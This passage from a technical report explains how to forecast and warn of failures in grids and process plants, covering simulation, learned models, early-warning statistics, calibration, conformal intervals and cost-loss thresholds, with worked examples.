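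Contingency analysis mostly fails because of its inputs. If the network model shows a switch as closed when it is open, every result that depends on the switch is wrong. The analysis also gives no result for a combination of failures that nobody put on the list. The standard calculation gives only the state in which the grid settles after a loss, so control rooms need separate stability tools for the swings before it settles. Sometimes the solver finds no solution, either for purely numerical reasons or because the grid may have no workable state after that loss. Operators should treat a missing solution as a warning until someone has checked it.

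### Running a plant ahead of the clock

Process plants use the same approach for changes that unfold over time. The simulator starts from current readings and calculates the next minutes or hours in small steps. For a tank with floor area *A*, inflow *q*<sub>in</sub> and outflow *q*<sub>out</sub>, the level *h* changes at the rate

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}}}{A}$$

Suppose a tank has a floor area of 10 square metres, a level of 3 metres and a limit of 5. Inflow and outflow are both 40 cubic metres an hour, so the level is steady until an operator raises the inflow to 60. The level will then rise by 2 metres an hour and reach the limit in one hour. A minute after the change, it has risen by only 3 centimetres, which a noisy gauge may not show, and a trend line through the past half hour is still nearly flat. The simulator can give almost the full hour's notice because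 it calculates the rise from the flows, while the gauge only measures the rise as it happens.

A real plant simulator solves many such equations together, including equations for the automatic controllers, which may correct the rise themselves. Equinor's manual outlines the routine in conceptual code that loads the live data, simulates the next hour, alerts the operator if any limit would be broken, then waits a minute and repeats. Each run ends with a status, including separate statuses for a calculation that did not settle and for bad input data. Builders should make those two conspicuous on the screen, because otherwise an operator may think an empty list of violations means no limit will be broken when the simulator has produced no forecast.

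Simulators become inaccurate when the plant no longer matches the equations. A leak, for example, adds an outflow that no flow meter measures. Deposits in a heat exchanger reduce its cooling, so the simulator forecasts temperatures that are too low until an engineer updates the heat-transfer coefficient. Restarting the simulation from fresh readings each minute limits the error, but the equations are still wrong, so the error in each new forecast grows the further ahead it looks.

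### Learning from windows of past readings

Engineers don't always have equations for the problem they want to forecast. In the plant that Ben Yosef studied, the company did not fully understand why one measured quantity kept exceeding its limit. Engineers can build a learned model without knowing the cause. The model has adjustable weights, and a training program changes them until the model's outputs fit a set of past examples.

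A builder makes the examples by sliding a window along the archive one minute at a time. Ben Yosef's window held 96 minutes of readings from 31 sensors, or 2,976 numbers. The label, or right answer attached to each window, was the next 12 minutes of readings from the sensor with the limit. A builder could instead label each window "yes" or "no" according to whether that sensor crossed its limit within the 12 minutes. Yes-or-no labels match the warning more directly but lose information about near misses.

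Windows that start a minute apart share 95 of their 96 minutes. If a builder assigns windows to training and testing at random, almost every test window has a near copy in the training set, and a model that has memorised the archive will score well. The split therefore has to be chronological. Ben Yosef trained on data from 1 June to 22 August 2023, tested on the following nine days, and rescaled the readings using figures from the training period alone. The handling of gaps was less strict, because it could fill a missing reading with the next valid one, which a live system would not yet have. Only about 1% of the values in the full archive were missing, so the effect was probably small.

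The model, a type of neural network called a temporal fusion transformer, forecasts quantiles as well as a middle value. Its 90% quantile is a level that the reading should stay below nine times out of ten. For a quantile *q*, a forecast *ŷ* and an actual reading *y*, the training penalty is

$$L_q(y,\hat y) = \begin{cases} q\,(y-\hat y) & \text{if } y \ge \hat y \\ (1-q)\,(\hat y-y) & \text{if } y < \hat y \end{cases}$$

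With *q* at 0.9, forecasting 90 when the reading turns out to be 100 gives a loss of 9, while forecasting 110 gives a loss of 1. Training therefore raises this output until readings exceed it about a tenth of the time.

The results show that rare peaks are hard to learn. The limit was 5.4, in units the company had disguised. The reading exceeded it in 404 of 119,232 training minutes, or 0.34%, and many of those minutes must have belonged to the same few episodes. In the test period, the middle forecast followed the general course of the reading but was too low at the peaks. When the reading reached 6, the forecast was about one unit too low and therefore below the limit, so an operator watching it would have had no warning of the breach.

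Two copies of the model, trained with the same settings and data, also scored very differently. The copy trained on a graphics processor had an average penalty of 0.14, and the one trained on a laptop had 0.48. Ben Yosef attributes the gap to the hardware, and continued with the worse copy because the better one would not run with the rest of the software. Whatever the cause, a threefold difference is a reason to repeat the training several times before trusting any one score.

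Ben Yosef then replayed a stretch of data from June 2025, almost two years after the training period, and used the 99% quantile to compensate for the low peaks. The model forecast a breach that occurred. This is encouraging, since many learned models deteriorate over two years. But the model has never run live in the plant, and the replay doesn't measure how often a 99% quantile would cross the limit on ordinary days, because Ben Yosef picked a stretch that contained a breach.

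The thesis also used the network to look for a remedy. A program altered the past flows in the input window, reran the forecast 4,853 times, and found that reducing the flow in two of the plant's seven parallel units lowered the forecast to 5.39. But the reduction had to start at 12:43, and the forecast used readings up to 13:02, so no operator could have carried it out. Even with the timing corrected, the method would be doubtful, because the network learned which flows and readings tend to occur together, and this may not match what happens when someone deliberately changes a flow. Equations of cause and effect are much better suited to predicting the result of such a change.

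Computing time also reduces the lead time. The forecast took under two seconds, but searching for a remedy and having a language model write a report brought the total to 4 minutes 43 seconds. That would leave the operator about seven of the 12 minutes.

Power companies use learned models where examples are plentiful. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Entergy Louisiana that uses smart-meter data to predict which local transformers are close to failing, so that crews can replace them first. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages, though any such count depends on the assumption that the replaced transformers would have failed. A utility owns so many transformers that even an uncommon fault recurs often enough for a model to learn from it. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator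 ERCOT, lists two machine-learning tools in current use, neither of which directly forecasts grid failures. One forecasts the charge in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and the other detects unusual market prices.

### Watching how quickly the system recovers

Early-warning statistics are meant for systems that approach a tipping point, where a slow change in conditions eventually causes an abrupt shift. For example, steadily growing load on a power grid can lead to a voltage collapse. The usual picture is a marble in a bowl that gets shallower as conditions worsen. The marble takes longer and longer to roll back after each nudge, which researchers call critical slowing down, until at the tipping point nothing pushes it back.

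The simplest description is the first-order autoregressive model:

$$x_{t+1} = \varphi\,x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here *x*<sub>t</sub> is the distance of the reading from its normal level at step *t*, *φ* is the share of that distance left one step later, and *ε*<sub>t</sub> is a new random disturbance with variance *s*². Slower recovery means a *φ* closer to 1. Two consequences follow. The correlation between one reading and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, equals *φ*, so it rises. And because old disturbances are still fading when new ones arrive, they pile up. Once the fluctuations have settled into a steady pattern, their variance *V* must satisfy *V* = *φ*²*V* + *s*², which gives

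$$V = \frac{s^2}{1-\varphi^2}$$

Suppose *φ* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the disturbances stay the same size. A deviation of 10 now shrinks only to 5.9 after five steps, instead of to 0.3. The variance about quadruples, from 1.3*s*² to 5.3*s*², even if the average reading has not changed.

*Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) sets out the usual procedure. The analyst first removes the slow trend from the data, since a steady drift by itself makes neighbouring readings alike. The analyst then slides a window, often half as long as the record, along what remains and calculates the variance and autocorrelation at each position. Kendall's *τ*, a rank correlation, measures whether each statistic is rising. It is 1 if every later value is higher than every earlier one, and around 0 if there is no trend.

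The signal can arrive late even in theory. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, give the variance near the commonest kind of tipping point as

$$V = \frac{\sigma^2}{4\sqrt{|\lambda|}}$$

where *σ* is the strength of the disturbances and |*λ*| is how far the slowly changing condition still has to go. When the system has covered half the distance, the variance is only 41% higher than at the start. It doubles at three quarters of the distance and reaches five times its original value at 96%.

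The theory also requires conditions to change slowly compared with how fast the system recovers. The two transformers at 70% do not meet this requirement. If an internal fault trips one of them, the grid jumps from one state to another, and there is no reason to expect any slowing in the earlier readings.

### False and missed signals

Early-warning statistics have had some successes. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review from 2026, describes an experiment in which Carpenter and colleagues gradually increased the pressure from predatory fish in a Wisconsin lake. Variance and autocorrelation rose before the food web shifted.

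Evidence from power grids comes mainly from simulations, and the usefulness of a warning sign depends heavily on which variable is measured. *Understanding early indicators of critical transitions in power systems from autocorrelation functions* (2013) found slowing down in small grid models, but autocorrelation rose early enough to be useful in only a few variables. The variance of voltages where customers draw power was a better indicator, including in a standard 39-node model of New England. In *Identifying System-Wide Early Warning Signs of Instability in Stochastic Power Systems* (2016), some nodes gave no clear warning.

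Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen explain how that can happen. A sensor often registers a mixture of the part of the system that is losing stability and other parts that are not. Suppose the unstable part contributes 1 unit of variance at the start and the rest contributes a constant 10. An alarm set to sound when variance has risen by half would go off 56% of the way to the tipping point if the sensor measured only the unstable part, but 98% of the way with the mixture. A flat variance is therefore weak evidence of safety, and an engineer who uses the variance to estimate the remaining distance will overestimate it.

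False signals are just as easy to produce. The variance *V* rises whenever the disturbances grow, even if *φ* stays the same, as could happen in a windier month on a grid with many turbines. A single large shock has a similar effect, which is why *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) advises checking that variance and autocorrelation rise together. That check helps but is not enough, because *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) points out that both can rise in a system with no tipping point if the disturbances are correlated over time and their character changes. Conversely, *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* (2016) reports that variability grew before market crashes without any slowing down.

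Early-warning statistics have mostly performed poorly on real records. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested them on plankton records from nine lakes, with 44 series that led up to an abrupt shift and 242 that did not. They chose the data processing that made the statistics most likely to detect the shifts, but most of the statistics still did no better than chance, and methods that combined several series did only slightly better. One reason is that few of the shifts showed signs of a true tipping point.

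In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) compared early-warning statistics with a simple baseline in ten beehives, five of which had a mite infestation and collapsed. With temperatures taken every 20 minutes, the AUC was 0.53 for variance, barely better than chance, and 0.38 for autocorrelation. The simplest measure, a falling average temperature, did best at 0.66, though ten hives are too few for exact figures. In their simulations of a colony, the warning signs took about 1,600 days of data to become statistically significant, and a year of data was not enough at any sampling rate.

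Researchers are trying to make the statistics more specific. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) proposes a method that tests whether variance is accelerating in the way theory predicts or merely drifting upwards, and uses the curve to estimate where the tipping point lies. It did well in simulations, but so did the older statistics, which then did less well on the lakes and hives, so there is reason to wait for field results. For now, a rise in variance can justify an inspection but is poor grounds for a shutdown.

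### Hybrids, fast substitutes and ensembles

Physical and learned models have different weaknesses, so builders often combine them. In one arrangement, a simulator makes the forecast and a learned model corrects its usual error. If the simulator's pressures have regularly been 2 bar too low at high throughput, the learned model adds 2 bar in those conditions. A careful builder makes the correction shrink to zero in conditions that the archive does not cover, so the forecast there comes from the simulator alone.

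Another arrangement builds the physics into the training. The training program minimises

$$\text{total penalty} = \text{forecast error} + w \times \text{violation of the physical equations}$$

where *w* sets how much the physics counts. For the tank, the violation would be the difference between the forecast change in level and the change that inflow and outflow imply. Stewart and colleagues describe such physics-informed networks for forecasting grid frequency and stability. The penalty discourages impossible forecasts but does not rule them out, particularly in conditions unlike those in training.

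Grid researchers are most interested in fast substitutes for the simulator. They run the full power-flow calculation on many grid states, then train a graph neural network to reproduce the results. These networks pass information along the lines of the grid, so they take its layout into account. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) says this approach can cut the time for a contingency study from overnight to near real time.

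The main difficulty is that the grid's layout changes slightly whenever a line goes out for maintenance, and some earlier substitute models had to be completely retrained each time. *Enhancing Power Flow Estimation with Topology-Aware Gated Graph Neural Networks* (2025) described most substitute models as not ready for practical use. *PhyPro-FM* (2026) criticizes earlier work for treating contingency analysis as curve fitting and neglecting both the physics and what engineers need.

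Rahman, Qin and Kekatos (2026), in *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network*, try to avoid training on outages by training their neural network only on the intact grid. To estimate the state after a line is lost, the program feeds each of the network's estimates back into the next round until the answer stops changing. They also derive conditions that guarantee the process will settle, and these conditions held for every outage they tested on a standard 118-node grid. MISO's grid has about 170 times as many nodes, and the method still has to be shown to work at that size.

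A substitute can be useful without replacing the simulator. Stewart and colleagues describe arrangements in which a network proposes an answer and a physical calculation verifies it. For contingency analysis, the substitute could screen all 10,000 losses and send those that look dangerous to the full solver. This would catch false alarms but miss any dangerous loss that the substitute had passed as safe. The builder should therefore set the threshold low enough that many harmless cases also go to the solver, and run the solver on a random sample of the rest.

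An ensemble is a set of forecasts run with different starting values, settings or models. If 10 of 50 runs cross the limit, the outcome is uncertain, but that 20% share needs calibration before anyone treats it as a probability. Averaging the runs also tends to cancel errors that differ between them. ERCOT describes a learned version, the random forest, which builds many decision trees from different parts of the data and combines their results. Ensembles do not help with errors that all runs share, such as those from a faulty flow meter that feeds every run.

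### Training for failures that have hardly ever happened

Safety-critical systems are designed to fail rarely, so a learned model has few examples of the failures it most needs to learn from. In Ben Yosef's training data, a model that always forecast "no breach" would have been right 99.66% of the time. Because most of the data comes from ordinary minutes, training mainly improves the forecasts for those minutes, which is probably part of why the forecast peaks were too low.

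A builder can increase the penalty for missing an event, or show the model more windows with events than the archive really contains. Both raise sensitivity, usually at the cost of more false alarms. Changing the mix also distorts the probabilities. If half the training windows contain a breach but the real base rate is *b*, the correction is

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_{\text{model}}}{1-p_{\text{model}}} \times \frac{b}{1-b}$$

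With *b* at 0.34%, a model output of 90% corresponds to a real probability of about 3%. Repeating the same few episodes also adds no new information, so a model trained on twenty copies of one pump failure still learns only about that failure.

Simulation can supply examples of failures that have never occurred. A grid simulator can remove any line under any load and record the result, and most models built to replace contingency analysis get their training data this way. But these models also learn the simulator's errors. Stewart and colleagues warn that training on a simulated grid depends on having good grid models, which the industry often lacks. The training data also includes only failures that somebody thought to simulate.

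Simulated data can differ from real data in less obvious ways. Proverbio and colleagues simulated bee colonies with random disturbances that were independent from one moment to the next. In the real hives, temperature fluctuations were strongly correlated over time and had more extreme values, and such noise can hide the warning signs. The lake study tested EWSNet, a neural network that its builders had trained on simulated tipping points, and it performed poorly on the real lakes.

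A sensible compromise is to train on simulated failures, adjust the model with real data from normal operation, and keep every real failure for testing. Even three or four real events can reveal that a model works only in simulation, though they are far too few to measure its sensitivity.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Lead time | Data needed | Outside past experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical simulation | Minutes to hours in a plant; for a grid, any time before the loss | Equations, ratings and good current readings; few or no past failures | Works as long as the equations still apply; misses whatever they leave out |
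| Learned model | Usually the horizon set in training, such as 12 minutes | A long archive with many separate events | Unreliable, often with no outward sign of it |
| Early-warning statistics | Unpredictable, and sometimes almost none | A long, dense record of a well-chosen quantity; no past failures | Can cover a new failure, but only a slow approach to a tipping point |
| Hybrids and ensembles | About that of their parts; fast substitutes save computing time | A simulator, plus an archive or many simulated runs | Better where physics limits the forecast; fast substitutes can fail outside the simulated cases |

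Simulation is the natural starting point when engineers have sound equations, especially for sudden losses that no trend in the readings could reveal. A learned model makes more sense when the cause is unclear and the event is frequent, as when transformers overheat or a plant exceeds a limit every week. Rare failures with no known mechanism are the hardest case. None of these methods handles them well, and adding a sensor or lowering an alarm threshold may help more than training another model.

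## Calibrating the forecast and deciding when to warn

A model's operators need to know whether events it forecasts at 20% happen about one time in five, and how high the probability has to be before they should act. The second answer depends on the first, because a rule for acting on probabilities fails if the probabilities are wrong.

### Building a reliability diagram

To check calibration, a builder collects past forecasts, groups them by stated probability and counts how often the event followed in each group. These are invented figures for 1,000 forecasts from one model:

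| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| 20% | 250 | 25 | 10% |
| 50% | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| 80% | 50 | 25 | 50% |

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against stated probability. The points for a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Here all four points lie below it, so the model overstates the risk. Its probabilities add up to 170 expected events, but only 87 occurred.

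Real models give many different probabilities, so the builder has to choose how to group them. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, show that this choice can noticeably change the diagram, and propose a method that picks the groups automatically. Chance also affects the observed frequencies. In a group of 50 forecasts, an observed frequency of 50% could easily be off by 14 percentage points, and in a group of five it means almost nothing. A later paper with the same main title, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), adds a band to the diagram that contains 90% of the curves a calibrated model would produce by chance. A curve that leaves the band suggests that the model is miscalibrated.

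### The Brier score

The Brier score puts the quality of a set of probabilities into one number. For *n* forecasts *p*<sub>i</sub>, with outcomes *y*<sub>i</sub> equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not,

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. A forecast of 80% adds 0.04 to the total if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. In the table, the 50 forecasts of 80% contribute 25 × 0.04 + 25 × 0.64 = 17. The other groups contribute 25, 25 and 12.3, which brings the total to 79.3. Dividing by 1,000 gives a score of 0.079.

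Forecasting the base rate of 8.7% every time would also score 0.079, so by this measure the model adds nothing. But if the builder replaces the forecast for each of the four groups with its observed frequency, so that 80% becomes 50%, for example, the score drops to 0.066, 18% better than forecasting the base rate. The model had useful information, but its wrong probabilities cancelled out the benefit.

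Statisticians express this by splitting the score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Miscalibration, here 0.014, is the average squared gap between stated and observed frequencies. Resolution, also 0.014, measures how far the groups' observed frequencies differ from the base rate. Uncertainty is the score of the base-rate forecast. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a split computed from groups is exact only if each forecast is first replaced by its group's average, so with wide groups the split doesn't quite describe the original forecasts.

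The Brier score also favors forecasting the true probability. If that probability is *q* and the model forecasts *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest, and so best, when *p* = *q*. A builder therefore can't improve the expected score by exaggerating a risk to be safe.

### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

The model in the table has an AUC of 0.82 before and after the relabelling, because the AUC depends only on the order of the risk scores, which relabelling does not change. Dividing every probability by ten would not change the AUC either. A high AUC is therefore no evidence of calibration. The Hypotension Prediction Index is a practical example, since a reading of 85 preceded hypotension 31% of the time.

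A model may be miscalibrated because its builder trained it on data with too high a proportion of events, or because it is now used at a site with a different base rate. A flexible model that has partly memorised its training data tends to give probabilities too close to 0% or 100%.

The two kinds of score can disagree sharply in weather forecasting. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* compared them for forecasts of unusually high pressure patterns by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The ranking-based score showed substantial skill for all ten days, but the Brier-based score showed none after day eight. Miscalibration may explain the difference, but the Brier-based score is also low for rare events that are hard to predict.

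### Recalibration

Recalibration converts the model's output into a better probability without changing the model itself. Logistic recalibration fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to past forecasts and outcomes:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The number *a* moves all the probabilities up or down, which corrects for a wrong base rate. If *b* is below 1, it pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle. With *a* = −1.1 and *b* = 0.8, the stated 80%, 50%, 20% and 5% in the table become 50%, 25%, 10% and 3%. The last should be 2%, but adjusting two numbers can't correct every shape of error.

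Isotonic regression is more flexible, because it assumes only that a higher output should never mean a lower risk. Suppose six forecasts in rising order had the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth outcomes are in the wrong order, so the method averages them, and the recalibrated probabilities are 0%, 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%. Six cases are too few to justify the certainty of 0% or 100%. The logistic method is usually better for a builder with a few dozen events, while one with thousands can use isotonic regression.

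Both methods need data that the builder hasn't used to train or test the model. Neither method adds information, so after recalibration a model that can't tell dangerous hours from safe ones will forecast close to the base rate. The correction also goes out of date as the plant changes, so it needs checking in service.

### Intervals from past errors

Many advisory models forecast a quantity, such as a pressure, and the operator needs to know how far off the forecast might be. Conformal prediction estimates this from the model's past errors. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. The builder trains the model on one part of the data, runs it on a second part and records the size of each error. For 90% coverage, the builder sorts the *n* errors from smallest to largest, takes the one at position 0.9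 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, and extends the interval by that amount on each side of the forecast.

With 99 past errors ranked by size, the 90th smallest sets the margin on either side of the forecast. If that error is 3 bar and the model forecasts 78 bar, the interval runs from 75 to 81 bar. An operator with a limit of 80 bar can see that a breach is possible even though the central forecast is below the limit.

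The method works with any model, and the errors don't have to follow a bell curve. But the new error must be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 errors, including the new one, is equally likely. The new error then has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true value.

Data from a running system break this assumption in two ways. Errors close together in time resemble each other, so a model that was 4 bar too low a minute ago is probably still too low. The system also changes, and errors from before a change are a poor guide to errors after it. Stocker and colleagues conclude that the dependence between errors does only mild damage if it fades quickly and conditions are otherwise stable. Changes in the system are more serious. In their simulation, when the average level jumped just after the calibration period,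 intervals meant to cover 90% of values covered about 84%.

### Adaptive intervals and their limits

Adaptive versions keep learning from new errors. Some give recent errors more weight or replace the oldest ones. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the target itself. If *α* is the share of misses the user will accept, the method builds each interval for a working share *α*<sub>t</sub> and then updates it:

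$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

Here miss<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and *γ* sets the speed of adjustment. With *α* = 10% and *γ* = 0.005, a miss lowers the working share by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.05 points. Nine hits balance one miss, so the long-run miss rate must settle at 10%. In Stocker and colleagues' simulation, this method kept coverage near 90% after the jump.

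Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run miss rate matches the target however the data behave, but convergence can be slow. With these settings, their formula guarantees only that the miss rate is within 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 forecasts, and within 1.8 after 10,000. Real performance is usually much better than this worst case. In their tests on share prices, fixed intervals failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while adaptive intervals kept coverage close to 90%. But an adaptive method adjusts only after it misses, and in a power station the first misses may matter most. Gibbs and Candès averaged coverage over two years of trading, so their results don't show how many misses came in the first days of the crisis.

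A long lead time makes the adjustment slower still, because nobody can score a 40-minute forecast until 40 minutes have passed. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, compare this delay with how long the errors stay similar to each other. A 40-minute delay does little harm if the similarity lasts several hours, but if it fades after ten minutes, the feedback is largely out of date when it arrives. The comparison predicted performance well in simulations with one simple kind of persistent error, and less well in other simulations.

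Faster adjustment can make forecast intervals too narrow. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (Oancea, 2026) tested several methods on 48 economic series. A strongly adaptive method gave narrower intervals, but its coverage fell below the stated level on 20 of the series.

The guarantee's most important weakness for safety is that it holds only on average across all hours. Suppose a plant is in trouble 1% of the time. Intervals that contained the true value in every quiet hour and missed it in every troubled one would still have 99% coverage. A builder should measure coverage separately for the hours when the system was close to its limit, even if there are few of them.

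### Ensemble spread

An ensemble gives a different estimate of uncertainty, based on how far its runs diverge, since they diverge more when the outcome is harder to predict. The usual check is the spread-skill ratio, which divides the typical spread of the runs by the typical error of their average. The ratio should be 1, and a lower value means the ensemble is overconfident. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that ECMWF's physics-based ensemble had a ratio of 0.65 to 0.7 for short-range forecasts of land temperature, rising to about 0.88 at five days. That ensemble is among the best in the world, so a builder can't assume that a home-made one has the right spread.

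Learned ensembles can also be too narrow. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading weather models, two fully learned and one hybrid, at points across the globe. The ranges that should have held 90% of outcomes mostly held fewer, and they did worse on extremes. By contrast, Wessel and colleagues found that two learned ensembles were well calibrated for temperature over land as a whole, even though one came from the GenCast family, which Asch and colleagues also tested. Averaging may explain part of the difference, because ranges that are too narrow in one region and too wide in another can look right overall.

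Asch and colleagues then applied an adaptive correction at each location, widening the range after a miss and narrowing it slightly after a hit. Average coverage came to within one percentage point of the target within days. Coverage of extremes improved but remained too low, particularly for heavy rain and snow, and the mathematical guarantee does not apply to extremes.

### Records as a test of unfamiliar conditions

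Operators most need a forecast when the system enters a state it has never been in. Weather provides the best public evidence on how well learned models predict such states, because some place breaks a local weather record every day.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, on records set after 2017. The 2020 data alone included more than 160,000 heat records, counting each location and time separately. The learned models did better than ECMWF's physics-based forecast on ordinary days, with a few exceptions. On records, the physics-based forecast was better for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The learned models forecast too few records, and the wider the margin by which a record was broken, the more they underestimated it. Zhang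 and colleagues concluded that such models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

Other researchers dispute that conclusion. These three models give a single value, and training on squared error pushes that value toward the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38, 40 or 42°C. The average is 40, so anyone who later examines only the days that reached 42 will find the forecast two degrees too low. Choosing more extreme days makes the gap larger, even if the model forecasts the average perfectly. The physics-based forecast is one simulated run rather than an average, so it can reach 42.

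Judging forecasts only on days when an extreme occurred also favours a model that predicts extremes too often, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on cases where the forecast, rather than the outcome, broke the record. The physics-based model still did better, but this test also compared an average with a single run. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the same isotonic method to convert each model's output into probabilities. After this conversion, GraphCast and FuXi gave more information about extremes, including records, than the physics-based model in most settings. Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion to the same data they tested on, so the result shows what the models could achieve after recalibration, not how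 they perform without it.

Wessel and colleagues found that 39–45% of heat records set in 2022 were hotter than every run in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2, a learned ensemble from Google. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%, so much of the problem was poor calibration. But the corrected ensemble overpredicted records, and they occurred only about 72% as often as it forecast.

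Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the record* that four learned ensembles beat the physics-based one on heat and cold records at lead times of two to ten days. Results for wind were mixed, and one small model was clearly worse. Much of the gain on heat came from fewer false alarms. Two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage on heat records came from cases where no record fell. For heat far beyond the old record, the physics-based ensemble predicted about eight times as many cases as occurred. The learned ensembles' predictions ranged from about a third too few to two and a half times too many. These ratios are rough because only 28 such cases occurred, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave. Some rankings also reversed when the researchers changed the dataset they treated as the truth.

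The evidence supports a warning against comparing a single average forecast with a safety limit, but not the broader rule that learned models fail beyond past experience. In Ben Yosef's plant study, for example, the neural network's middle forecast was too low at the peaks. A builder should compare a high quantile of the forecast with the limit, or state the probability of crossing the limit.

Weather models are also trained on data from the whole globe, an advantage most plant models lack. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that record heat in one place may resemble an ordinary summer in another. A model of a single distillation column has no data from other columns, so its probabilities for conditions outside its training data deserve much less trust than its performance on ordinary days would suggest.

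### When acting is worth the cost

With calibrated probabilities, the warning threshold follows from simple arithmetic. Let *C* be the cost of acting, *L* the loss that the action would avoid if the event came, and *p* the probability of the event. Acting costs *C* every time. Not acting costs *L* if the event comes and nothing otherwise, which averages *pL*. Acting is therefore cheaper when *C* is less than *pL*, or

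$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule and have used versions of it since the 1920s. *L* includes only the loss that the action prevents. If a shutdown would save half of $1 million worth of equipment, *L* is $500,000.

The cost-loss ratio is low in the few real cases that Richardson lists: about 3% for farmers protecting drying raisins from rain, 2–5% for orchard owners, 1–12% for airlines loading extra fuel and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. Ratios in safety-critical systems may often be even lower, since a check can cost a few hundred dollars and an explosion many millions. A threshold of 50%, the default in many software packages, would then be far too high.

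An ensemble of 50 runs can't produce a raw probability between 0 and 2%, so it is of little direct help to an operator whose threshold is 1%. Richardson calculates that for rare events and low ratios, forecasts can keep becoming more valuable as the ensemble grows to hundreds of runs. A forecast with a poor Brier score can still be valuable to users with low ratios. ECMWF's five-day forecasts of heavy rain, an event with a base rate of 2%, had a Brier score only 6% better than always forecasting the base rate would have. Yet users with a ratio close to 2% could obtain about 60% of the saving that perfect forecasts would bring.

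It is probably better to set the warning threshold in advance, based on how users weigh missed events against false alarms, than to choose whichever threshold worked best on past data. In *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, Sarlin and von Schweinitz compared the two approaches in models that warn of financial crises. The best threshold on past data kept changing as new data arrived, and thresholds fixed in advance from users' preferences did as well or better on new data. This result probably also applies to safety-critical systems, because the events they warn of are rare too.

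The rule minimises average cost, but an organisation that could not survive one large loss may reasonably act at a lower probability than the rule sets. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) extends the analysis to such cases. The rule also requires a monetary value for injuries and deaths, and managers who avoid stating one still imply it when they choose a threshold.

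### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose that a dangerous event occurs in 10 of 10,000 operating hours, and that a model catches 90% of these events and gives a false warning in 2% of the other hours.

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 9 | 200 | 209 |
| No warning | 1 | 9,790 | 9,791 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of 209 warnings are true, a positive predictive value of about 4%, because quiet hours outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1.

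Responding to every warning can still save money. If each response costs $2,000 and avoids a $100,000 loss when the warning is correct, responding to all 209 warnings costs $418,000 and avoids $900,000 in losses. Responding saves money as long as each response costs less than about 4.3% of the loss a correct warning avoids. At $5,000 per response, the total exceeds $1 million, and ignoring the model would be cheaper.

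But 4.3% is an average over all the warnings, and the threshold depends on the weakest ones. Suppose the real risk was 1% during the 100 weakest warnings, and one of them came true. Responding to all 100 at $2,000 each costs $200,000 and avoids a $100,000 loss. The builder should raise the threshold to remove these warnings, even though responding to the full set was worthwhile. A positive predictive value above the cost-loss ratio therefore shows that a warning system is better than none, but not that its threshold is right.

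### When operators stop responding

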